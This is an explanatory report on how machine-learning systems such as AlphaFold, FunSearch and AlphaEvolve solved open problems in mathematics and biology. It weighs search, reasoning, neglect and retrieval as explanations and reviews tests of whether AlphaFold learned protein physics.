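# Machine-learning contributions to open scientific and mathematical problems since 2020: what capability they required

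## What a solved open problem can tell about the solver

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no published answer. Since 2020, machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, have solved several open problems in biology and mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The company's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write programs that produce better mathematical objects and faster algorithms. More recent systems have proved or disproved conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

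A system can solve an open problem through insight, through an enormous number of trials, or through competent work that nobody had bothered to do, and the finished answer may look the same in each case. The answer alone therefore may not show that the system has an ability people lack, even when, as with many of these problems, people had already looked for the answer without finding it.

### Predictions, constructions and proofs

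Some results are predictions that researchers can check by measurement. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, and researchers compare the predicted structure with one determined by experiment. They can do this for many proteins, so the evidence includes AlphaFold's success rate.

A construction is an explicit mathematical object, such as a set of points or an algorithm, whose existence proves a bound or refutes a conjecture. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives the example of circle packing, where the task is to fit n circles into a unit square without overlap and maximise the sum of their radii. A candidate answer is a list of centres and radii. A short program checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and the sum of the radii is then a new bound. Adamczewski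 and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems, say that such tasks have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that the object is hard to find but easy to check. Most open problems have no such gap, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. A program can confirm that a construction works, but repeated failures to find one do not show that none exists.

Experts can check a proof line by line, or someone can write it as a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. This check settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still judge whether that statement matches the original question. The two may not match if the question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741, for example, uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent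 disproved the problem under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open.

### Language models, verifiers and inference compute

Most of the recent systems contain a language model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same model can fail on a question in one run and answer it in the next, so each attempt has a probability of success. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it run programs, search the literature and keep notes.

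A verifier is any procedure that checks a proposed answer, such as a scoring program, a laboratory measurement or a proof checker. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to work on a problem after training. Users can have it go toward longer reasoning, more attempts, or several copies of the model running at once.

How much extra computation helps depends heavily on the verifier. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, attempt a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. When the researchers used automatic methods such as a majority vote to pick one final answer, those methods often missed the correct answers, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

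### Three explanations

Superhuman understanding, as an explanation of a result, means that the system grasped something about the subject that no expert had, and that the result depended on it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to grasp something. The definition requires dependence because a system might know things experts don't and still have found a particular answer by trial and error. Superhuman search means that the system proposed and tested far more candidates than people could, each of which a competent person could have proposed. Human-level reasoning at scale means that the system made arguments a good specialist could make, but made more of them, worked for longer, or covered more fields than one person does.

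More than one of these can be true of the same result. A system might work out the outline of a construction by ordinary argument and then choose its numerical constants by testing a million values.

The boundaries between search, reasoning and understanding are also blurry. Liu places systems such as AlphaEvolve between brute force and intelligence. A learned model chooses which construction to try next, which Liu regards as a form of intuition, and this makes it possible to complete searches that brute force could not. Yet the search stays inside a narrow space that people fixed in advance, and a program checks every candidate. Search also becomes harder to distinguish from reasoning as the candidates grow. Trying ten thousand lists of numbers is plainly search, but writing ten thousand drafts of a ten-page proof, of which Lean rejects all but one, could be called either. Reasoning at scale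 approaches understanding when an argument joins distant fields. Each step may be routine to some specialist, even though none of them had thought of the combination. One of Liu's principles for designing mathematical agents is that "compute can buy intelligence", and the hope behind it is that ten well-organised people with an IQ of 140 could match one person with an IQ of 400.

Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), between three possible forms of greater-than-human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Search and reasoning at scale correspond roughly to speed and collective superintelligence, and understanding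 corresponds to quality. However, Bostrom was describing whole systems, while the three explanations concern the origin of a single result. He also held that the forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others (*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter).

A model can solve a problem faster than a person without being better at the mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives a hypothetical example based on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. A person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes in less than half the time, although it is slower at the mathematics.

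### Neglect and retrieval

Two other explanations compete with the three above because neither requires unusual ability. The problem may have stayed open because few people tried it (neglect), or the system may have reproduced an answer someone had already published (retrieval).

Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, who curates the main online catalogue of Erdős's problems. They write that mathematicians had forgotten these problems until the catalogue revived interest, and that the solutions modified well-known techniques in straightforward ways. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes current models as "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a job he calls tedious and thankless for people.

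Not all of these problems had been neglected. Problems 90, 146 and 183 were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had written numerous papers and proved partial results on each before an AI system solved it. Those partial results are better evidence that the problems were not neglected than that they were difficult, because, as Adamczewski and Bloom caution, even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

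Liu gives a clear example of retrieval. In January 2026 a language model appeared to have solved Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most cases are less clear, because a solution may repeat a published proof, adapt one, or combine known results in a way that counts as legitimate research, and experts can find it hard to tell which has happened. The date at which a model's training data ends rules out copying from later papers, but not from older, forgotten sources.

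*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter control, the "AlphaZero Test", proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. In this test, a theorem prover must prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a large body of modern geometry. A system that passed could not have looked up the answer and would have had to develop some substitute for the missing theory.

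### Observations that separate the explanations

An ablation removes or weakens one part of a system to test how much the result depended on it. The obvious part to weaken is the language model. If search explains the result, a weaker model should still reach it given more attempts, but it should keep failing after any practical number of attempts if the result depended on rare understanding.

For some constructions, more attempts can make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and a scoring program ranks them. On a circle-packing task, the system using gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, fell short of AlphaEvolve's reported score of 2.93794 within the normal budget, but reached 2.93957 after 50 more rounds. This may not hold for proofs. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five leading models the same budget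 on their 68 problems, only the newest, GPT-6 Astra, resolved any. However, they report larger budgets only for Astra, so the other models may have had a low chance of success rather than none.

Brown and colleagues saw both patterns on programming-contest problems. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while every model in the Pythia family stayed at zero. They also point out that any model that gives each possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts, so the comparison is meaningful only at a feasible budget. The comparison also requires a reliable verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that if a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, no number of further attempts lets a weak model match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

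Experimenters can also remove the search machinery or the human help. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs, with two simple ways of sampling programs from a language model, on nine mathematical problems at $20 each. The better of the simple methods matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. Expert hints seemed to matter more. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published circle-packing bound in all three runs when its instructions included advice on circle packing, and in one of three when they included minimal advice, though three runs is a small sample. The researchers then reformulated one problem, an inequality for which a smaller bound is better, so that the search covered a larger class of functions. Every method improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, so part of the ability behind such a result belongs to the people who set up the problem.

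Researchers can also test a system by changing its inputs. For example, they can replace the amino acids that hold a protein's fold together. A system that has learned the physics should then predict a different shape, whereas one that relies on resemblance to known proteins may predict the original one. In mathematics, researchers can restate a problem in unfamiliar terms or pose a closely related one. Success on altered inputs is evidence against retrieval, but not by itself evidence of superhuman understanding, because a competent specialist would also handle the change.

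After a problem is solved, experts may digest the result, turning a correct but opaque proof into one that people can understand and reuse. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts how a mathematician, Sothanaphan, translated the machine's formal proof for Erdős problem 728 into a conventional argument. Experts can also learn from constructions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers read FunSearch's code for a variant of the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line. They noticed that the code used an index i only through its remainder on division by 4, which revealed a symmetry.

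If experts understand a result within days and soon improve it, the idea was probably within their reach, so search or human-level reasoning becomes the likelier explanation. This inference is uncertain because following an argument is easier than finding it. A result that experts cannot follow is also poor evidence of reasoning beyond theirs, since a computer's check of a million cases can be too long for anyone to follow and still contain no insight.

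### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a system solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirm the exponential pattern it implies on 128 individual mathematics problems.

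Suppose a system has probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt and makes k = 5,000 independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.999^5000, or about 0.0067, so the system has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A system with p = 0.5 needs only seven attempts to reach 99.2%. If the developers of each system announce the solution but not the failures, outsiders cannot infer p from the announcement.

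The formula also shows how much a search depends on the model behind it. If p is one in a million, a search of 5,000 attempts has only about a 0.5% chance of success, and reaching 99.3% takes roughly five million attempts. With a better model that raises p a thousandfold, about 5,000 attempts are enough to reach 99.3%.

The same calculation applies when k is the number of problems instead of attempts. A system with a 0.5% chance of solving each of 1,000 unrelated problems will solve five on average, and again has about a 99.3% chance of solving at least one. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao objects for this reason to developers announcing their successes and leaving out their failures.

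Even a full count of attempts needs interpretation. In further runs by Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in one of three. But a single attempt could last many hours and include many abandoned ideas, so a high success rate per attempt can still involve a lot of search within each one. Attempts are also not always independent, since evolutionary systems build new candidates from old ones. The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, varies enormously between problems. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a small fraction of problems with extremely low p determines how the average success rate grows with more attempts, so an average over a list of problems is a poor estimate of p for any one of them.

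## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a compact shape that determines much of what the protein does. Myoglobin, an example in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (2026), stores oxygen in muscle because its chain forms a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. The structure prediction problem is to work out a protein's shape, down to the positions of its atoms, from the order of its amino acids.

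In 1961, Christian Anfinsen's refolding experiment showed that, with some exceptions, a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape. This gave biologists reason to think they could predict the shape from the sequence. Measuring one protein's shape in the laboratory often takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes AlphaFold 2, reports that around 100,000 different proteins had a measured structure, compared with billions of known sequences. Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

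### Partial methods and blind tests

Before AlphaFold 2, researchers had several methods that each worked on some proteins. They could simulate the forces between atoms until the protein settled into a stable shape, but computers could fold only small proteins this way, of about 10 to 80 amino acids (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). If a related protein had a known structure, researchers could use it as a template. From the early 2010s, they also used mutations in a protein's relatives to infer which of its parts touch. For most proteins with no close relative of known structure, predictions were still far less accurate than structures determined by experiment.

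Since 1994, researchers have compared these methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have recently measured but not published, or will soon measure. Entrants receive the sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. Developers had previously tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this practice can bias predictions toward the known answer even when researchers are careful.

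The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as follows. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They find the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of the measured position, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 100, the score is

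GDT = (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83.

Bouatta and colleagues roughly equate a score of 70 with a correct overall shape and 90 with correct atomic details as well. Above 95, the prediction matches the measured structure to within experimental accuracy. For the hardest proteins, those with no detectable relative of known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018.

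### What related sequences reveal

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for similar sequences from other organisms. It lines them up so that corresponding amino acids share a column, which gives a multiple sequence alignment. Here is an invented alignment of four short sequences, with one letter for each amino acid:

| Organism | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
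| A | M | K | L | **D** | A | G | **R** | V |
| B | M | K | L | **D** | S | G | **R** | V |
| C | M | R | L | **K** | A | G | **E** | V |
| D | M | K | I | **K** | A | G | **E** | V |

Positions 4 and 7 change together. When position 4 holds the negatively charged D, position 7 holds the positively charged R, and when position 4 holds the positive K, position 7 holds the negative E. If the two amino acids touch in the folded protein, their opposite charges attract and help hold it together. A mutation that reverses only one of the charges puts two like charges side by side and may damage the protein, so the organisms that survive tend to be those in which the other position has changed as well. Biologists call this coevolution and use it to infer that two positions are close in space even when they are far apart along the chain.

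Four sequences are far too few for this inference. Organisms A and B might be closely related, and so might C and D. The pair would then have changed only once, and the pattern could be chance. Two positions can also vary together because each touches a third. An alignment of many different sequences helps to tell these cases apart, which is why the size of the sequence databases matters so much for AlphaFold.

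### From the alignment to a structure

Earlier programs reduced the alignment of related protein sequences to summary statistics, such as a correlation for each pair of positions. The first AlphaFold used a neural network to turn such statistics into likely distances between amino acids, and other software then built a structure to fit those distances. AlphaFold 2 takes in the alignment itself and outputs atomic coordinates, so its developers could train all the steps together to reduce the error in the final structure.

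The network works on two tables. One has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each position. The other, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 100 amino acids has 100 × 100 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that the network adjusts as it calculates, and the entry for positions 4 and 7 comes to encode how those two amino acids lie relative to each other. AlphaFold can also use a few related structures as templates.

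Jumper and colleagues named the part of the network that refines these tables the Evoformer. It consists of 48 blocks in a row, each of which does three things:

1. It updates the pair table from the alignment. For each pair of positions, it multiplies the numbers at the two positions within each sequence and adds up the products over all sequences. Statisticians measure correlation with similar sums, so coevolution can show up here without anyone choosing a formula for it.
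2. It makes the pairs consistent with one another. If amino acids i and j are 5 Å apart, and j and k are also 5 Å apart, then i and k can be at most 10 Å apart. The network therefore updates each pair using the two other sides of every triangle that contains it.
3. It feeds the pair table back into its processing of the alignment. It does this through attention, an operation that calculates how much weight each item should give to every other item. A pair that looks close in space can then change which positions the network compares in the sequences.

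The structure module turns the result into a shape. It represents the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly shifts and rotates them using the pair table and their current positions. The links of the chain don't constrain these moves, so every part of the protein can move at once without dragging its neighbours along. The module then predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another. Finally, a conventional physics program removes small faults such as overlapping atoms, though Jumper and colleagues found that this did not make the structure more accurate.

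AlphaFold then feeds its output back through the same network, a procedure called recycling. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained additional structure modules to predict a structure after each of the 48 blocks on each of four passes, for a total of 192 structures. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network reached the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged parts of the structure several times and needed nearly its full depth.

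AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately that amino acid is placed relative to its surroundings. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, this score had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured accuracy. Biologists can therefore often tell which parts of a prediction to trust before anyone has determined the structure experimentally.

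The network learned all these operations from examples. Jumper and colleagues trained it on structures released by April 2018, adjusting it to reduce the distance between predicted and measured atom positions. They also hid parts of the alignments and trained it to fill them in. They then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions and the measured structures.

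### The result at CASP14

AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in 2020. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that it had a median GDT of 92.4. Of the 92 protein domains (compact units that assessors score separately), 87 scored above 70 and 58 above 90.

CASP's official ranking adds up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result lies above the average. AlphaFold's total was 244.0, and the next best group, BAKER, had 90.8. A z-score depends on how the other entrants did, so errors in ångströms are easier to interpret. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest proteins, AlphaFold usually scored above 80 GDT and the second-best models below 60. During the contest, Nick Grishin,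 one of the assessors, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

The blind test makes cheating unlikely, but a system could still do well by recognising relatives of proteins in its training data. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer protein chains, excluding any that closely matched an older structure. The median error was 1.46 Å, higher than at CASP14, partly because they scored whole chains instead of domains. This set may still have included more distant relatives of older structures. At CASP14, however, AlphaFold had a median GDT of 87 on proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, so looking up a similar shape cannot explain most of its success.

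Protein structure prediction had been a central problem in biology for half a century, and CASP14 had 146 entries, so neglect of the problem does not explain AlphaFold's success either.

Superhuman search explains little of AlphaFold's accuracy. AlphaFold made five predictions for a typical protein and ranked them by its own confidence. The top-ranked prediction had an average GDT of 88.01, and the average over all five was 87.32, so choosing among them added only 0.69 points. The team describes searching harder for only a few proteins. For one of these, ORF8, the researchers tried several alignments, ran an experimental version of the network repeatedly and chose among the results mostly by confidence. They report that an improved version reached the same overall accuracy without such interventions.

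### What the accuracy depended on

Jumper and colleagues tested how removing sequence databases affected AlphaFold's accuracy. Removing the Big Fantastic Database, a collection of about 2.2 billion sequences, lowered the average score on the CASP14 proteins by 0.4 GDT. Removing MGnify, another large database, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, far more than the sum of the two, because each had made up for the loss of the other. Even with both removed, most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

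The size of the alignment explains this pattern. Accuracy fell substantially when a typical position had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it improved little above about 100. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape early on, but can refine that shape without it.

LmrP, a protein that switches between a shape open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside, provided an unplanned test of the same point. AlphaFold's first five predictions were nearly identical. The researchers tried to get the other shape by supplying only templates that had it, but with 5,702 sequences in the alignment, the templates had little effect. With no alignment, the predictions followed the templates, and with the top 30 sequences put back, the network produced the second shape. For this protein, the evolutionary evidence in the full alignment had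 outweighed direct examples of a different structure.

No single part of the architecture accounts for the result. For instance, the triangle step has two versions, and a network with only one of them still predicted accurate structures, though using both worked better. Training on predicted structures improved accuracy considerably, but the network also reached high accuracy when trained only on measured structures.

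People supplied much of what these experiments show to be necessary. Experimental biologists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, which had about 175,000 entries by 2021. Others had sequenced organisms from soil and seawater. An outside researcher, Martin Steinegger, suggested building AlphaFold's alignments from such sequences, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* (2026). The designers knew from the theory of coevolution that an alignment contained information about shape. They also built geometry into the network through the triangle updates and a structure module that gives the same answer however the protein is turned. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also credits decades of structural biology and earlier statistical methods, along with the new machine learning.

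In training, AlphaFold learned a rule that connects an alignment to a structure, and no person had written down a rule nearly as accurate. It is therefore hard to describe AlphaFold as human-level reasoning at scale, since it does not produce an argument that a specialist could have made or could check line by line. It may have superhuman understanding, but biologists already knew why coevolution reveals contacts, and its advantage could in principle come from applying that knowledge to far more data than a person can handle. It might also have learned something about protein physics, which researchers test by giving it altered sequences.

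### AlphaFold 3 and later systems

The CASP14 figures are now mainly of historical interest. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. It replaces the old structure module with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness in steps.

Predictions for single proteins, however, had little room left to improve, and their average accuracy hardly rose between the 2022 contest and CASP16 in 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited accuracy of the experiments. Some predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest corrections to the measured structures. In the contest's official assessment of single proteins, *CASP16 Protein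 Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that at least one group had predicted the correct overall fold for each target. They judged AlphaFold 3 better than AlphaFold 2, especially at estimating its own confidence, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the overall gain modest.

Many of the remaining failures occur where one of AlphaFold's sources of information is missing. For example, an antibody and the foreign molecule it binds have not evolved together long enough to accumulate matching mutations, so an alignment provides little evidence of where they touch. Predictions for three of the eight such complexes at CASP16 were poor. Almost all RNA predictions were inaccurate unless a related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that there are far fewer RNA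 structures to learn from, although RNA may also be harder in itself.

Searching through many candidate structures can make up for some of this. The most successful group on antibody complexes, kozakovvajda, generated many candidate arrangements with a traditional physics program and refined them with versions of AlphaFold. The best groups on protein complexes in general also beat standard AlphaFold 3, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* attributes this to better alignments, better choices of which parts of the sequence to model, and large-scale sampling. But when the organisers gave every group about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the targets, accuracy did not generally improve. Most groups were poor at picking the best model from a set.

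Developers of later systems have tried different ways to get around the shortage of data. DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, and an academic project, OpenFold, set out to build an open equivalent with funding from drug companies. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that five companies had helped train the project's model, OpenFold3, on 20,167 private structures of proteins bound to other molecules, without revealing the structures to one another. The new version made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original version and about 40% for Boltz-2, a competing open model. The work had not been peer reviewed, but the gain fits the view that scarce data was limiting the accuracy of these predictions.

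Biohub (2026), a research organisation, took a different approach with ESMFold2, which builds on a language model that Biohub trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences in the hope that it would learn the rules of folding from them. Biohub claims that ESMFold2 scores highest on standard tests of predicting how proteins bind to one another and to antibodies.

General-purpose language models have also begun to predict structures. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes models that design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, but lists predicting complete structures as a clear weakness. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures. Their accuracy dropped sharply without the databases, and they were barely better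 than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

The 2026 contest, CASP17, concentrated on the remaining weaknesses. Its priorities included antibody complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA, proteins with several shapes, and proteins with few known relatives (CASP, 2026). The first results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidates. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it cannot show whether predictions of antibody complexes have become reliable.

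### Predicting a structure and explaining how it forms

News coverage often described AlphaFold as solving "the protein folding problem", a phrase that covers at least two problems. One is structure prediction, which means working out a protein's final shape. Another is explaining how the chain folds into that shape, including which intermediate shapes it passes through, how long it takes and why it does not get stuck on the way.

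In the late 1960s, the biologist Cyrus Levinthal described the puzzle of how proteins fold so quickly. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just five positions, the chain would have 5^100, or about 10^70, possible shapes. Bouatta and colleagues cite an estimate that a protein of this length would need about 10^52 years to find its folded shape by random trial, far longer than the age of the universe. Yet most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. Biophysicists now think the chain's energy falls as it approaches the folded shape, which guides it there like a funnel, but many details remain unknown.

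AlphaFold's predictions do not settle these details. Its 192 intermediate shapes are stages of a calculation, although they may look like a film of a protein folding. The calculation starts with every amino acid at the same point and allows the chain to break, neither of which can happen to a real molecule. A real chain also folds under physical forces alone, whereas AlphaFold can skip that process because the alignment contains evolutionary clues about which parts of the finished protein touch.

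The training data also limits what a prediction means. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold to give the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, where most structures come from crystals. In a living cell, a protein may move between several shapes or have no fixed shape in some regions. Bouatta and colleagues therefore compare AlphaFold to a powerful new experimental technique that gives biologists a structure but does not explain how it forms.

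## What tests show about AlphaFold's grasp of protein physics

A protein usually settles into a shape with low free energy, which depends on its amino acid sequence and the positions of its atoms. A program that could calculate this energy accurately and search through enough shapes could predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone, without the sequences of related proteins. Some researchers think AlphaFold learned to approximate this energy during training. Others think it uses pattern matching to link the sequences it receives to structures in its training data.

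Both accounts explain why AlphaFold is accurate on natural proteins, but they imply different results when researchers alter the inputs. A network that had learned energies should respond to replaced amino acids, distinguish good structures from bad ones without an alignment, and find both shapes of a protein that has two. A network that matches patterns should tend to keep predicting the shape of the protein's relatives, and do worse on proteins unlike those in its training data.

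The word "energy" can mean two things here. At a fixed temperature, the probability p of finding a molecule in a given shape falls exponentially as the energy E of that shape rises, so

E = −kT ln p + constant,

where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. *Can We Extract Physics-like Energies from Generative Protein Diffusion Models?* applies the same idea to diffusion models, the kind of network in AlphaFold 3. It defines a model's "learned energy" as −ln p, up to a constant, where p is now the probability that the model gives to a structure. The learned energy matches the physical one only if shapes appear in the training data as often as they do in nature. The Protein Data Bank doesn't meet this condition, because few of its proteins appear in more than one distinct shape.

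### Ranking structures without an alignment

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape and a learned energy function to refine and judge it. To test whether it could judge shapes without the alignment, they used 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys (candidate structures of varying accuracy). They gave AlphaFold only a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template. They hid the decoy's sequence and most of its side-chain atoms, because AlphaFold became overconfident when the two sequences matched.

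They scored each decoy by multiplying three numbers:

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM.

The first two are AlphaFold's estimates of its local and overall accuracy. The third, the TM-score, measures how similar two overall shapes are on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it compares the decoy with AlphaFold's output, so the score falls if the network predicts a different shape.

The average rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true accuracy was 0.925. DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, reached 0.831, and the Rosetta program's energy function, which experts designed by hand, reached 0.760. Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold's own predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could identify accurate structures even for proteins it failed to predict well itself.

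AlphaFold might have memorized some of the 133 proteins during training, so Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on proteins from CASP14. Selecting structures by the score again gave better ones than every method entered in CASP14's accuracy-estimation category. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that many of the more successful methods at CASP16 for picking the best of several thousand models used AlphaFold's pLDDT or a slight modification of it.

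If AlphaFold predicts poorly without alignments because it lacks a search, adding one should improve those predictions. Roney and Ovchinnikov linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to generate candidate structures and one to score them. They repeatedly adjusted the input to the first copy to raise the score from the second. This raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, although the search sometimes got stuck on poor structures.

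These results are good evidence that AlphaFold learned a function that measures how well a sequence fits a shape, but weaker evidence that it learned protein physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that has its optimum near the real structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is. A network could acquire such a function by learning which stretches of sequence accompany which local shapes in known proteins.

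### Folding pathways

In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) asked whether the intermediate structures that prediction programs produce resemble the stages of real folding. They collected laboratory data on 170 proteins and tested eight programs, including AlphaFold 2, for which DeepMind provided one series of intermediate structures per protein.

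Some proteins fold in a single step and others pass through an intermediate shape. AlphaFold's series distinguished the two kinds with an accuracy of 0.613, where guessing would give 0.5. A formula that used only chain length reached 0.656. For proteins that fold in one step, the point at which AlphaFold's series folded had a correlation of −0.23 with the logarithm of the measured folding rate. The sign was right, but the researchers had too little data to call the result significant. They also compared AlphaFold's intermediates with measured ones for nine proteins. For all but the two smallest, the similarity was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

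One series per protein is weak evidence about AlphaFold, but RoseTTAFold, a related network that produced 200 series for each protein, also did no better than chain length. The more important limitation is that an energy function could be accurate near the folded shape and poor elsewhere. Outeiral and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may model the energy well around the final structure.

Later experiments found more agreement with real folding. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) cites work by Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold 2 without alignments or templates and obtained intermediates consistent with experiments and physical simulations. Mehta, an independent researcher, shrank and slightly blurred AlphaFold 2's weights, the numbers set by training. As the damage reached more of the network, the predicted structure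 of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, lost its internal contacts in the order established by folding experiments. Random changes of the same total size produced broken chains.

The ordering is hard to explain if the network stores only finished structures. But Mehta tested just three proteins, had a clear experimental order for only one, and used a reduced alignment because larger alignments suppressed the effect. Mehta also makes no claim about the speed or sequence of events in a real molecule.

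### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins change part of their structure from one fold to another, often when they bind a partner. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 of these proteins whose two folds were probably both in AlphaFold 2's training data. They made more than 280,000 predictions with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two techniques that vary the input sequence alignment to encourage different shapes. Together, the methods found both folds for 32 of the 92. On its own, AlphaFold 3 found both for seven, even though the researchers supplied many of the relevant binding partners.

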